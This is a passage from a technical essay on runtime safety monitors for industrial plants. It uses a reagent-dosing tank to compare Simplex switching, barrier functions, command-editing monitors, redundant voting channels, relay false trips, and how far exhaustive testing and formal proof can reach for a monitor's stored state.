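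A car meets new obstacles all the time, so it may need to recompute on the spot. The tank's table changes only when the recipe does, and if it were recomputed on the spot, outsiders would also have to trust a large device and whatever supplies the new model. The numerical results are also approximations. On a standard three-dimensional problem, the size of Weekly and Bayen's unsafe region matched the reference to within 0.04%, which is good evidence but not a proof. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) goes further by translating computed reachable sets into a form that a theorem prover can check.

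### Handing over to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture* has a complex, unverified controller, a simple, verified safety controller, and a decision module that switches between them based on a region of safe states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the safety controller can keep the plant safe from that state onward. The decision module must switch to the safety controller before the plant leaves the recoverable states, so designers commonly leave a margin equal to the furthest the plant can move in one tick.

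In the tank, the safety controller could keep the pump off. Up to 300 mL is recoverable at working temperature, and the pump delivers at most 150 mL a minute. A decision module that runs once a second has to take over at 297.5 mL, because the pump can deliver another 2.5 mL before the next run. One that runs once a minute would have to take over at 150 mL. The monitor in the first table doesn't need this margin because it adds each dose to the estimate before allowing it.

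Early Simplex designs ran all three parts as software on one computer, so an operating system crash could disable the safety controller too. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) moved the safety controller and decision module to a dedicated hardware device and left the rest in software. In an industrial case study, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak (2009) verified the decision logic with model checking, an automated search through a model's states, and then generated the circuit description from it.

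*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes a version that protects against malware. A PC balanced a pendulum upright on a moving cart, while an FPGA held the safety controller and decision module. The FPGA also timed the PC's control program with a small state machine and three timers. The program's execution time normally varied by only about 0.6 microseconds, so injected code that took longer would trigger a switch to the safety controller. If malware imitated the normal timing, the FPGA would still check the pendulum itself.

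That narrow range came from a computer with interrupts disabled and the program running on its own core. The sensor readings reached the FPGA through a separate microcontroller, which an outsider would also have to trust.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is safe only if the safety controller and decision module execute correctly in every control cycle. The region of states the system treats as recoverable must also match the real plant. If scale in the tank's cooling pipes halves the cooling, 300 mL is no longer recoverable, and the decision module switches too late even if it executes correctly.

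### Testing the plant against its proof

A proof about a plant is a proof about a model of it. ModelPlex, a method described in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), provides a way to check whether the plant's measured behavior fits the model. An engineer first proves offline that every state the model can reach is safe. ModelPlex then derives an arithmetic formula that is true of two successive states only if the model could have moved from the first to the second. The monitor evaluates this formula on the measured values at each step. If the formula is true, the safety proof also covers the new state.

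One kind of formula checks the controller's decisions, and another checks whether the plant is behaving like the model. The second kind could expose the tank's missing catalyst. At the estimated 202 mL, the reaction should give off about 40 kJ a minute. If the temperature readings don't show this heat, the model no longer describes the tank and Rule D's estimate is worthless. Such a test can fail only after the plant has departed from the model, so the designer has to leave enough margin for a response. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to plants that, like the tank, have a quantity no sensor measures.

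Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer (2019), in *HyPLC*, connected this kind of proof to PLC programs. Their tool translates PLC code into a model that a theorem prover can combine with equations for the plant, and translates a proved model back into PLC code. They tried it on the first stage of a water treatment testbed, where the original program closed a tank's inlet valve when the water reached a fixed level. The prover found that the tank could overflow, because nothing limited the inflow between two scans. The corrected program closes the valve when

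inflow > (highest safe level − present level) / scan time

If a tank has room for 4 more litres and the scan takes one second, the valve may stay open only while the inflow is at most 4 litres a second. Checking this takes one subtraction, one multiplication by a constant and one comparison.

Garcia and colleagues also compared both programs with four days of recorded data. The valve and pump commands in the data differed from the original program on 439 occasions and from the corrected one on 238. Many of these were start-up periods or slight overshoots, so the figures are a better measure of false alarms than of danger avoided.

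The proof in *A Formal Verification and Implementation Stack for Programmable Logic Controllers* (Mitsch and Garcia, 2024) assumes that a valve closes at once, that the inflow stays constant during a scan, and that the PLC calculates with exact real numbers. The corrected program lets the water come closer to the limit, so a valve that takes five seconds to close would matter more than before. As printed, one condition in the model seems to test the wrong tank's level. In this logic, a run ends if none of the alternatives applies, and the proof holds trivially for that run, so such an error can leave some cases unproved without any warning. Mitsch and Garcia plan further work that includes provably correct numerical approximations.

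### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* replaces a table of safe states with a formula. It gives each state a number h that is zero or more when the state is safe. The plant stays safe if h never falls faster than in proportion to its present value:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall approaches zero too. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) turns this condition into a limit on the command. In the tank, h can be 300 − m, which gives

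feed ≤ k × m + α × (300 − m)

With α at 0.5 per minute, a warm tank holding 200 mL may receive up to 70 mL a minute, and one holding 300 mL up to 30. A cold tank holding 290 mL may receive only 5. The check takes two multiplications, however large the plant's range of states.

Most barrier filters replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. This usually means solving an optimisation problem at every step, and general-purpose solvers don't always finish in a fixed number of operations. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that avoids the solver. For a single safety condition with limits on each input, *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) shows how to find the exact answer in at most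 2n steps for n inputs. A sign-off layer that only allows or refuses commands needs neither method, because it can just evaluate the barrier inequality.

Barrier functions work on fast machines. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests on an F-16 in which the system adjusted a human pilot's commands to keep the jet within limits on g-force, altitude and position. But published FPGA designs from 2025 and 2026 don't seem to include barrier functions. For example, the interlock in *On the Design of a Slow Control Interlock System* (2026) ranks faults by priority rules and has no model of the plant. It uses 37.6% of a small FPGA's lookup tables and 9.4% of its flip-flops.

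The harder part is finding a suitable h, as *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) notes. The plant's actuators must be able to satisfy the inequality in every safe state. Some researchers train a neural network to serve as h, but then someone has to show that the network meets the condition. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks this while the system runs, and only for the states that the system could reach in the near future. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a statistical test that limits the chance of a false alarm, but a safety device needs a limit on missed violations.

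### Letting the controller supply the proof

The monitor can leave the hard calculation to the untrusted main controller. In *Certified Control* (2021), the controller sends each proposed action with a certificate, which is evidence that the action is safe, and a small monitor checks the evidence. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

Suppose four tanks share one cooling system, and a computer has to fit all their doses into an eight-hour shift. It may have to search a huge number of schedules. The monitor checks the proposed schedule by running Rule D's update for each tank and each minute, which takes 1,920 updates, and comparing the tanks' total with the cooling limit. At a million updates a second, that takes about two milliseconds. The check doesn't depend on how the computer found the schedule, and a faulty certificate can only lead to a refusal,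 as long as the checker and its model are right.

Approving a whole plan takes memory, because the monitor must store the plan to check that the controller follows it. At eight bits per dose, the schedule takes 15,360 bits. The monitor can avoid this by checking one step at a time, if stopping after any step is safe. Where it isn't, each certificate must include a safe way to stop. *Planning to Stop* (2026) does this for robots by certifying an emergency brake along with the planned motion. The certificate covers only a finite period, and it holds only if the robot's controller follows the motion within the certified bounds.

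The evidence also has to describe the real plant. Certified Control authenticates sensor data so that the main controller can't alter them when passing them on, but this adds a cryptographic circuit to the monitor. For the tank, the data are a few numbers from a flow meter and a thermometer, whereas a robot among moving objects first has to locate them. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), the barrier check took 2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while detecting the hazards in two camera views took 458 milliseconds on a graphics processor. If the detector misses an object, the barrier check can pass a command that makes the robot hit it.

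## What should the monitor do when it refuses a command?

The simplest way to refuse a command is to leave the monitor's contact open, so the command never reaches the actuator. This suits the mixing tank's reagent pump, because missing a dose doesn't harm the tank. It doesn't help when the danger comes from the controller failing to send a command.

| Response | In the mixing tank | Where it fails | Extra state bits |
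|---|---|---|---|
| Block the one command | The pump stays off | The stirrer has stopped and the controller doesn't restart it | 0 |
| Hold the last outputs | All four devices stay as they were | The pump was running and keeps running | 4, one per device |
| Substitute another command | The pump runs at 10 mL a minute instead of 150 | The substitute obeys the rule but doesn't suit the batch | Depends on the rule |
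| Drive the plant to its safe state | The monitor cuts all power | Reagent already in the tank keeps reacting | 1, to keep the power off until a reset |

### Suppressing and inserting commands

The monitors Schneider studied can only halt a system. Ligatti and colleagues extended them to *edit automata*, which can let an action through, suppress it, or insert a different one. Such a monitor should be *sound*, meaning it lets no incorrect run through, and *transparent*, meaning it doesn't change correct runs.

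The FPGA monitors that Lanotte and colleagues build for PLCs replace incorrect commands with correct ones. The PLC's system software, not the user's program, sends an "end" signal when each scan finishes. While the PLC follows the rule, the monitor passes everything through. Once the PLC breaks the rule, the monitor suppresses the PLC's commands until "end" arrives, then inserts a correct series before letting "end" through. For example, if the rule requires a "stirrer on" command in every scan of a batch and a corrupted PLC sends "stirrer off" and "open drain", the monitor suppresses both and sends "stirrer on".

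A monitor that can insert commands can enforce deadlines. In one example, a PLC that receives a request to open a valve between two water tanks must close the valve again within a set number of scans, well before the second tank could overflow. If the PLC misses the deadline, the monitor closes the valve. The rule needs a deadline because a finite-state monitor of this type can't enforce a rule that the PLC could put off obeying forever.

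Lanotte and colleagues prove that their monitors are sound and transparent, never deadlock, never get caught in an endless series of edits, and keep these properties in a network of PLCs. The proofs assume that malware can't forge or drop the "end" signal, and that every scan takes less than half the time allowed, which leaves the other half for the monitor's own commands. They also assume that malware never makes a scan exceed its time limit, since that would shut the PLC down and the intruder wants to stay in control. That is a reasonable guess, but an ordinary crash can also stop a PLC mid-scan. The "end" signal that triggers the monitor's insertions would then never arrive, so the tank's monitor would need its own timer to detect that the signal is missing.

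An inserted command is also only as safe as the written rule. Where the rule permits several actions, the method lets the monitor insert any of them, even one that doesn't suit the plant at that moment. Another of their rules, meant to reduce wear, forbids a valve from opening and closing within three consecutive scans. As defined, it seems to apply to separate blocks of three scans, so a valve could open in the third scan and close in the fourth. An hourly total has the same weakness at the boundary between hours.

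*Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) points out that a monitor often can't delay or suppress actions in a reactive system, which has to keep responding to its surroundings. For these systems, researchers developed *shields*, which must produce an acceptable output at every step without delay. The software that generates a shield treats the problem as a game against the controller and the surroundings, and searches for the states from which the shield can always produce an acceptable output. The shield then keeps the system within those states.

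### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Suppose the warm tank holds 300 mL of unreacted reagent, the most that Rule D permits, and the monitor responds to a bad command by cutting all power. The stirrer and the cooling stop, but the reaction continues. The reagent can still release 600 kJ, enough to heat four litres of water by 36 °C, and the rising temperature speeds up the reaction.

Turning off only the pump and the heater would be safer. The reaction then gives off 1 kW of heat, just little enough for the cooling to remove, and slows down. If a thermostat on the cooling keeps the tank at working temperature, only 15 mL of reagent remains after half an hour. Cooling the tank as hard as possible would be a mistake, because reagent stays unreacted in a cold tank.

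A monitor contact wired in series with the controller's can stop the stirrer or prevent it from starting, but can't keep the stirrer running if the controller switches it off. For that, the monitor needs a second contact in parallel with the controller's. If a parallel contact welds shut, the device will run regardless of any command, so parallel contacts belong on the stirrer and the cooling but never on the pump or the heater.

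### Keeping a safe way to finish

The monitor can rely on a finishing sequence only if the controller hasn't already made it impossible. Rules A to D still let the controller dose a tank whose stirrer is broken. The monitor therefore needs a further rule that allows a command only if the monitor could still bring the plant to a safe state afterwards without the controller's help.

Let F be the set of plant conditions from which the finishing sequence works under every disturbance the designer has allowed for. The monitor allows a command only if every condition that could result is also in F. If the plant starts in F, each allowed command leaves it there, so the finishing sequence still works when the monitor refuses a command, no matter how many commands came before. In the Simplex architecture, F is the region of recoverable states.

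Fisman and Sudit define a related quantity, the best score that any continuation of a given history can still achieve. If a safe run scores 1 and an unsafe run scores 0, this quantity stays at 1 as long as some safe continuation exists. It can never rise, so a command that lowers it to 0 is irreversible. Their "consultant" recommends next actions that preserve the best score. Of the five standard ways of scoring a run that they study, only scoring by the worst step guarantees that a consultant can always list every such action. A safety rule scores runs this way. Their definition is too optimistic for a plant, though, because it counts continuations that are safe only if nothing goes wrong in the plant, whereas the definition of F excludes them.

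The tank's finishing sequence needs working stirring and cooling, so the monitor can refuse every dose unless a sensor on the shaft shows that the stirrer is turning and another shows that coolant is flowing. This check is stateless, and it also prevents reagent from collecting in an unstirred tank. It can't help if the stirrer breaks after the dose has gone in. Covering that case requires either a finishing sequence that works without stirring, such as flooding the tank with cold water, or a stricter limit on unreacted reagent.

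The sequence takes little memory. Two bits record whether the tank is running normally, reacting, cooling down or finished, and a timer that counts the 1,800 seconds in half an hour takes 11 more. Rule B's timer and Rule D's register already exist, so the tank needs 13 extra bits. If the reaction might run at half its expected speed, the timer has to cover an hour and takes 12 bits. A plant with ten stages, each with its own way to finish, needs four bits to store the current stage, and the sequences can go in read-only memory.

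After the monitor refuses a dose, it can wait, because the tank is still in F. It has to take over only when waiting another tick could take the plant out of F. It shouldn't start the sequence after every refusal, because a faulty or hostile controller could then ruin a batch with each bad command.

### Two or three channels

A protective device can also fail. Control Global's *A major cyber threat to critical infrastructures is from ... the electric utilities* (2013) reports that a synchronism-check relay, which should stop a breaker from closing out of step, was the root cause of at least one incident that destroyed a generator's transformer. Designers often guard against such failures with several *channels*, complete copies of the monitor that vote on each command. Suppose each channel wrongly allows 1% of dangerous commands and wrongly refuses 1% of safe ones, and the channels fail independently.

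| Arrangement | Dangerous commands allowed | Safe commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can refuse | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two channels, both must refuse | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, two must refuse | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A shared design error or a shared bad sensor would make these figures far too optimistic.

Stateless channels are easy to compare because they should give the same answer for the same inputs, so a disagreement that lasts more than a tick or two reveals a fault. Stateful channels can disagree even when none is faulty, because one of them missed a sample earlier. How long that error lasts depends on the rule.

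| Stored value | What the channel missed | How long the error lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A's flag | A "stirrer stop" command | Until the next stop |
| Rule B's timer | A brief spell of heating | Until the timer should have run out, or the heater runs again |
| Rule C's seven totals | A 2.5 mL dose | 60 to 70 minutes |
| Rule C's token bucket | A 2.5 mL dose | Until the bucket is full again |
| Rule D's estimate | A 2.5 mL dose | Halves every 7 minutes in a warm tank, never shrinks in a cold one |
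| Lifetime count of breaker openings | One opening | For ever |

Meanwhile, the channels may give the same verdict on every command, so comparing their verdicts reveals no fault. Power engineers call a defect that goes unnoticed until another event exposes it a hidden failure. Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021) report in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* that such failures cause protective devices to operate wrongly and can disable several nearby components at once, which makes cascading blackouts much more likely.

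The channels can find the error early only if they compare their stored values as well as their verdicts. Three channels can all adopt the median of their three totals, which immediately removes the effect of one missed dose. Voting on each binary digit separately would be simpler but dangerous. In hundredths of a millilitre, totals of 327.67 and 327.68 mL are 32,767 and 32,768, which differ in all 16 binary digits. If the third channel has failed and reads zero, it decides every digit, so the vote gives zero, while the median would be 327.67 mL.

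Two channels have no median, so the cautious choice is for both to adopt the worse value, such as the higher total. If each channel has its own flow meter with a random error of about 0.01 mL a second, adopting the higher total every second overstates the volume entering the tank by roughly 20 mL an hour. Adopting it only at the end of each ten-minute block reduces the error to less than 1 mL an hour.

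Healthy channels also disagree near a limit. If their totals are 597.4 and 597.6 mL, the first would allow another 2.5 mL and the second would refuse it. Like the separate rule circuits, each channel has to record only the commands that the joint verdict allowed, or the two totals would drift further apart.

A channel that has restarted can assume the worst-case total and vote to refuse until its window has passed. In a group of three, a single false refusal from either of the others would then stop the pump. Copying a total from another channel is quicker, but if that total is wrong, two wrong channels can outvote the right one. A compromise is to copy the higher of the other two totals, but only if they nearly agree. A faulty channel could also corrupt a healthy one through any link used to copy values, so an engineer can no longer test each channel entirely alone.

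### False trips

Even a monitor that rarely refuses safe commands can produce more false refusals than correct ones. Suppose it checks 1,000 commands a day and wrongly refuses one safe command in 10,000, or about 36 a year. If the controller sends a dangerous command once a decade, operators will see about 365 false refusals for every correct one. They will reasonably conclude that a refusal means a faulty monitor, and look for a way to bypass it.

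Relay engineers call the avoidance of false trips *security* and the ability to act when necessary *dependability*. The two often conflict. In the Aurora hazard, as GE Digital Energy notes, the delay that prevents false trips also gives an attacker time to reclose the breaker. EPRI rated several ways of detecting that a generator has separated from the grid on both qualities:

| Method | Pick-up time (cycles) | Security | Dependability |
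|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in voltage angle | 1 | Low | High |
| Rate of frequency change | 6–10 | Medium | Medium |
| Rate of frequency change and frequency | 5 | Medium | Medium |
| Rate of frequency change and estimated angle | 2 | High | Medium |
| Synchronised measurements across the grid | 10 | High | High |

The last method is expensive and relies on a communications network. The method that estimates the angle trips the generator only once the generator leads the grid by more than 40 degrees. EPRI's example machine, which gains 3 Hz per second, takes about 16 cycles to get that far ahead, so the two-cycle figure in the table presumably excludes this wait. EPRI concludes that no method is completely reliable.

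#### The Quanta tests

In 2011, the consultancy Quanta Technology tested commercial Aurora relays for the utility Dominion. According to Control Global, the devices were Cooper's iGR-933 and Schweitzer's SEL-751A. Quanta connected them to a real-time grid simulator and subjected them to faults, load switching and power swings (the oscillations that follow a sudden change in load). It found technical shortcomings and concluded that no single device was reliable enough for general use.

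Control Global's *Latest Aurora information*, by Joe Weiss, summarises Quanta's findings as frequent misoperation and poor security when the grid's frequency was away from normal. Weiss objects that Quanta tested conditions the devices weren't designed for. He argues that they are meant for very fast out-of-step events, and that other relays already handle slow faults and frequencies below 59 or above 61 Hz.

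This answers only part of the criticism. Other relays may make an Aurora device unnecessary at 58.9 Hz, but they don't stop it from tripping there. Low frequency means the grid is short of power, and that is the worst time to disconnect a generator by mistake. Disabling the device outside 59 to 61 Hz would also leave a gap in protection. At full load, EPRI's example machine would gain 6 Hz per second and pass 61 Hz when it was only 30 degrees ahead, before the device reached its 40-degree threshold.

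Quanta's own position is also unclear. Later in 2011 it prepared the EPRI report, which rates the angle-estimating method "high" for security and cites the Cooper device's manual for it. Perhaps the rating describes the method in principle, and the tests exposed weaknesses in the devices as built.

Field evidence is more favourable but thin. *Aurora mitigation status and lack of industry credible response* (Weiss, 2014) reports that devices the US Department of Defense was demonstrating with a utility recorded several dozen grid events and sent no false trip signals. If there were 36 events, a device that tripped falsely on 5% of disturbances would still have had a 16% chance of sending no false trips. None of the events had the combination of angle changes that would call for a trip, so the data don't show whether the devices would stop a real attack.

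Weiss reports that several utilities cited the Quanta study as their reason for not installing Aurora devices, although Control Global puts their price at under $1,000 each. He suspects that utilities also feared the devices would bring their substations under stricter security rules.

#### Planning for a bypass

Operators will sometimes have a good reason to override a rule, such as a flow meter failing during a batch. If the monitor doesn't allow this, someone may wire round the whole device. A better bypass suspends one rule, leaves the others in force and expires by itself. A half-hour timer that counts seconds takes 11 bits, and one more bit can record that the bypass is on.

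The monitor can also restrict when the bypass is available, as CERN does for masking its beam loss detectors. The tank's monitor could accept a bypass of Rule C only while the stirrer is turning and Rule D's estimate is below 100 mL. If the flow meter has failed, the monitor has to calculate that estimate from the pump's maximum speed until someone repairs the meter.

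## How much state can be exhaustively tested or proved correct?

The mixing tank's monitor needs ten state bits for Rules A and B, and the finishing sequence and the timed bypass add 25 more. Someone then has to check, by testing, proof or both, that the larger monitor gives the right answer in every state. Regulators differ on which of these methods they accept.

### What regulators mean by "simple"

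The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is concerned that identical digital devices may share a design error and fail together. A plant can address this concern by adding a second system of a different design, or by testing the device so thoroughly that no such error could remain. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) requires these tests to cover every combination and every sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every transition between operating modes, and to check all outputs in each case. The tests must also cover analogue inputs over their whole range and beyond both ends. These requirements apply to FPGAs too, because the NRC treats logic written in a hardware description language as software.

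No device with memory could pass a literal requirement to test every sequence of inputs, because a sequence can be any length. The NRC's earlier wording called for testing every possible sequence of device states, which has the same problem. A workable interpretation is to test every input in every reachable state, checking both the output and the next state. Any longer sequence is a series of these steps, so the device will handle it correctly if it handles each step correctly.

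The NRC acknowledges that, apart from a few simple designs, digital systems can't be fully tested. Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) report in *Realization of an Automated T-way Combinatorial Software Testing Approach* that qualifying a device by testing it fully "has never proven to be practical".

Aviation defines "simple" hardware more loosely. Its standard for electronic hardware, DO-254, dates from 2000, and the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) explains how US manufacturers can apply it. A custom chip is simple only if a comprehensive combination of tests and analyses can ensure that it works correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions. The assessment covers the number of clocks, state machines, states and transitions, and how independent the parts are, but there is no numerical limit. EASA, Europe's regulator, uses the same definition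 in *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*.

A proof can help an aircraft chip qualify as simple, because analysis counts toward that classification. At a US nuclear plant, the owner would have to present the proof as an alternative approach and justify it separately. A monitor with 90 state bits might therefore count as simple in an aircraft but untestable in a nuclear plant.

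The general safety standard IEC 61508 uses "low complexity" in a different sense, to describe a system in which every component has well-defined ways of failing and engineers can fully determine how the system behaves after a fault. A limit switch that cuts a motor's power through a relay qualifies. A one-bit monitor on an FPGA probably does not qualify, because nobody can list every way a chip with millions of transistors might fail. The 2010 edition is still current, but the International Electrotechnical Commission lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on a third edition. It is also moving the material on semiconductors into a new part, 61508-2-1.

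Another measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a design, and its usual limit is 10. *Complexity Analysis of an FPGA-Based ESF-CCS* (Mayaka and Jung, 2017) compares two designs for the logic that starts a reactor's emergency equipment. Moving from a PLC to an FPGA reduced the score from 15 to 8 for one function and from 14 to 9 for another. Part of the improvement came from separating functions that had shared a processor. The measure also ignores memory, so a 32-bit counter gets the same score as a three-bit one.

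### How long exhaustive testing takes

Suppose a monitor has ten input bits, and a test bench can load any state directly and run ten million tests a second. With n state bits, exhaustive testing takes 2^(n + 10) tests.

| State bits | Example | Time to test everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rules A and B | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 | | 1 minute 47 seconds |
| 35 | Rules A and B, finishing sequence and bypass | 41 days |
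| 40 | | 3.6 years |
| 70 | Rule C's seven totals | 3.8 billion years |
| 90 | Rules A, B and C, including Rule C's timer | 4 million billion years |

Faster equipment hardly helps, since a thousand test benches working in parallel could cover only about ten more bits in the same time. Each input bit doubles the test time, just as each state bit does, so a second flow meter with an eight-bit reading would multiply every time in the table by 256. Skipping states that can't occur helps more than faster equipment, but testing Rule C and its timer would still take about 11 million years.

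Giving the rules separate circuits, as described earlier, reduces testing time the most. Testing Rules A and B (10 bits), the finishing sequence (13 bits) and the bypass (12 bits) separately takes 1.4 seconds instead of 41 days, provided each circuit still has only ten inputs, including any from the other circuits.

To load states directly, chip designers add a *scan chain*, a test mode that links the flip-flops into one shift register. An intruder could use the same mode to clear Rule C's totals, so the designer needs a way to disable it permanently before the device enters service. An output that reports the current state without changing it is safer. Gargantini notes in the lecture slides *Testing per FSM* that embedded systems often include such an output to make testing easier. If this state output is reliable, a tester can find every wrong output and wrong transition by making the device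 take each transition once.

### Testing a sealed device

Some devices have neither a scan chain nor a state output, so a tester can only send inputs and observe outputs. On these devices, a test that takes every transition once can miss a fault. Suppose a faulty version of Rule A's circuit ignores "stop". The sequence "start, stop" triggers the fault, but the output looks correct until someone requests heat.

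Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 worked out how to find all such faults with what is now called the W-method. Each test has three parts:

1. A series of inputs that takes a correct device to one of its states. For Rule A, this is either no input at all or "start".
2. Further inputs, covering every possible series up to a certain length.
3. A series of inputs that reveals the device's state. For Rule A, one heat request is enough, because only one of the two states permits heating.

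If the specification has n states and the device has at most m, the middle part of the tests must include every sequence of up to m − n + 1 inputs. The opening and closing parts show that the device has at least n different states. That leaves at most m − n others, and m − n further inputs are enough to reach any of them. One more input tests each transition out of that state. Peleska and Huang (2021) prove in *Test Automation* that a device that passes all these tests matches its specification.

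The proof depends on the device having no more than m states. Rule A's circuit should have two, but a designer could have added others by mistake or on purpose. With three possible inputs (start, stop and heat), the method needs the following number of tests:

| Undeclared state bits | Most states the device can have | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | 8 | 6,560 |
| 3 | 16 | 43 million |
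| 4 | 32 | 1.9 million billion |

The tests in the last row would take about 190 years at ten million inputs a second. Each extra state multiplies the number of tests by three, and each extra bit doubles the number of states.

A better method can reduce the number of tests but can't avoid this growth. With enough extra states, a device can work like a combination lock, behaving correctly until it receives one secret series of commands and then permitting everything. A tester who doesn't know the combination has to try every possible one. Lee and Yannakakis explained this limit in a 1996 survey of the field.

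Testing needs far fewer inputs if the device has no undeclared states. Peleska and Huang calculate that the total then grows at worst with the cube of the number of states, multiplied by the number of different inputs. A small device could be tested quickly if the tester could run it at full speed, but Rule B's counter goes up once a second, and a monitor with a secure clock has no input for speeding it up. The counter has 302 values, and the heater and drain signals have four combinations. Testing every transition takes about 455,000 ticks, or a little over five days. Allowing for ten undeclared states would extend this to about 15,000 years.

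A tester can't learn the maximum number of states from outside the device, so someone has to count the flip-flops in the design and confirm that the chip contains that design and nothing more. The method also requires a reliable way to restart the device before each test, and the device must always respond to the same series of inputs in the same way.

### Proving Rule C

A proof can cover every state of Rule C's 80 bits without checking each one. It relies on an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no tick can make false. The circuit allows a dose only if its seven ten-minute totals plus the dose come to at most 600 mL, then adds the dose to the newest total.

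The seven totals always add up to at least the last hour's reagent and at most 600 mL, but this invariant is too weak for the proof. It allows a state in which the circuit has recorded a fresh dose under the oldest block. When that block expired, the dose would disappear from the record too early. The proof has to show that the device never reaches such a state.

A stronger invariant has two parts: each total equals the reagent that entered during its own block, and the seven totals add up to at most 600 mL. Suppose the monitor starts with all totals at zero and a tank that has received no reagent for 70 minutes. Both parts are then true. After that, only three things can happen:

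- The circuit refuses a dose, and nothing changes.
- The circuit allows a dose. The newest total goes up by the right amount, and the circuit has already checked that the sum stays within 600 mL.
- A block ends. The oldest total drops out, the others move along one place, and a new total starts at zero. Each total still matches its block, and the sum can only fall.

Both parts therefore remain true at every tick. The seven blocks always cover at least the last 60 minutes, so no more than 600 mL can enter in any hour. After a power cut, the circuit puts 600 mL in the newest total instead of zero. The argument still works if we count all the earlier reagent as having entered at that moment.

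The length of this proof depends on how many kinds of event can change the memory. It would therefore be no longer for a device that stores 61 one-minute totals, even though that device would have at least 610 state bits.

The proof uses ordinary whole numbers, but the circuit has a fixed number of bits. Suppose the designer builds a ten-bit adder because 600 fits easily. If the totals stand at 600 mL and the controller requests 1,023 mL, the sum should be 1,623. A ten-bit adder drops 1,024 and gives 599, so the circuit allows the dose. An 11-bit adder fixes the fault. Finding such errors requires checking the proof against the actual circuit bit by bit, usually with software.

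### Where automatic tools get stuck

Model checking, the automated search mentioned earlier, starts from the device's power-on state. It adds every state the device can reach in one tick, then every state reachable from those, and continues until it finds no new ones. If none of these states breaks the rule, the device is correct. Rules A and B together have only 604 reachable states, so the search finishes almost at once.

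For larger designs, symbolic model checkers represent sets of states as formulas instead of listing each state. In 1990, Burch, Clarke and colleagues used this method on a processor pipeline with more than 10^20 states, more than Rule C can reach. Whether the method works depends on the circuit's structure as well as its size. Multiplication is especially hard to check because, in the usual representation, the formulas grow exponentially with the number of digits. Rule D already uses shifts and subtractions instead of a general multiplier.

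Large counters are simple, but searching all their states can take a long time. A 32-bit counter that goes up by one each tick adds only one new state per round, so the search takes 4.3 billion rounds. At a thousand rounds a second, that is about 50 days.

*Bounded model checking* checks whether any series of inputs can break the rule within a fixed number of ticks. The tool makes one copy of the circuit for each tick and searches them all together. It is good at finding faults that appear early, but finding one that appears only when a 24-hour timer expires would take 86,400 copies at one tick per second.

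Induction avoids the long run by checking a single tick from any state where the invariant holds. Without a good invariant, the tool may start from impossible states, as the PLC verification tool described earlier did. For Rule B, it might start with the counter at 301 even though the heater was on five ticks ago. Checking 301 ticks in a row could exclude this state, but that again requires 301 copies of the circuit.

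An engineer can supply the missing fact that the counter never exceeds the number of ticks since the heater was last on. Checking one tick is then enough, however wide the counter is. Some tools search for such facts automatically but don't always find them.

### Testing fewer cases

In a 2019 report for the Idaho National Laboratory, Elks and colleagues at Virginia Commonwealth University describe *bounded exhaustive testing*, an approach meant to make the NRC's test practical. Many combinations of inputs and states are equivalent for safety purposes, so a tester can sort them into groups and try a few from each. The key assumption is that this reduction preserves the properties of the original states.

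For Rule B, a tester might sort the counter's values into 0, 1 to 299, 300 and 301, and try only 1, 150 and 299 from the large group. If the circuit that detects 301 ignores the highest binary digit, it also responds to 45 (301 minus 256), so the drain can open after 45 seconds. The chosen values all still pass if the tester loads them directly. Showing that the values from 1 to 299 are equivalent requires analysing the circuit, which is much of the work of a proof.

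The programme's main method is *t-way testing*, which covers every combination of values for any t inputs but not every combination of all the inputs. For example, four inputs with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests cover every pair of values. Elks and colleagues cite a NASA database in which 67% of failures were triggered by a single input, 93% by two or fewer, and 98% by three or fewer. Across several applications, combinations of up to six inputs accounted for all failures. In an experiment on aircraft collision-avoidance software, six-way tests found all the errors.

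Such figures cover only past failures in particular programs, so they don't support Elks and colleagues' inference that six-way testing can find every bug. Accidental faults may well follow the same pattern, but someone who hides a trigger can make it depend on 20 inputs.

T-way testing can also cover the order of events. Together, the tests include every possible order of any t events, and the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of events. Three-event tests would include "start, stop, heat", which reveals whether Rule A's flag fails to clear. They might not reveal a fault in Rule C, which depends on how much reagent has entered and when.

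The 2019 report is a plan for an experiment on a device similar to a smart sensor. One of its research questions is whether t-way testing can provide evidence comparable to exhaustive testing, and under what assumptions.

### Assembling a controller from proved blocks

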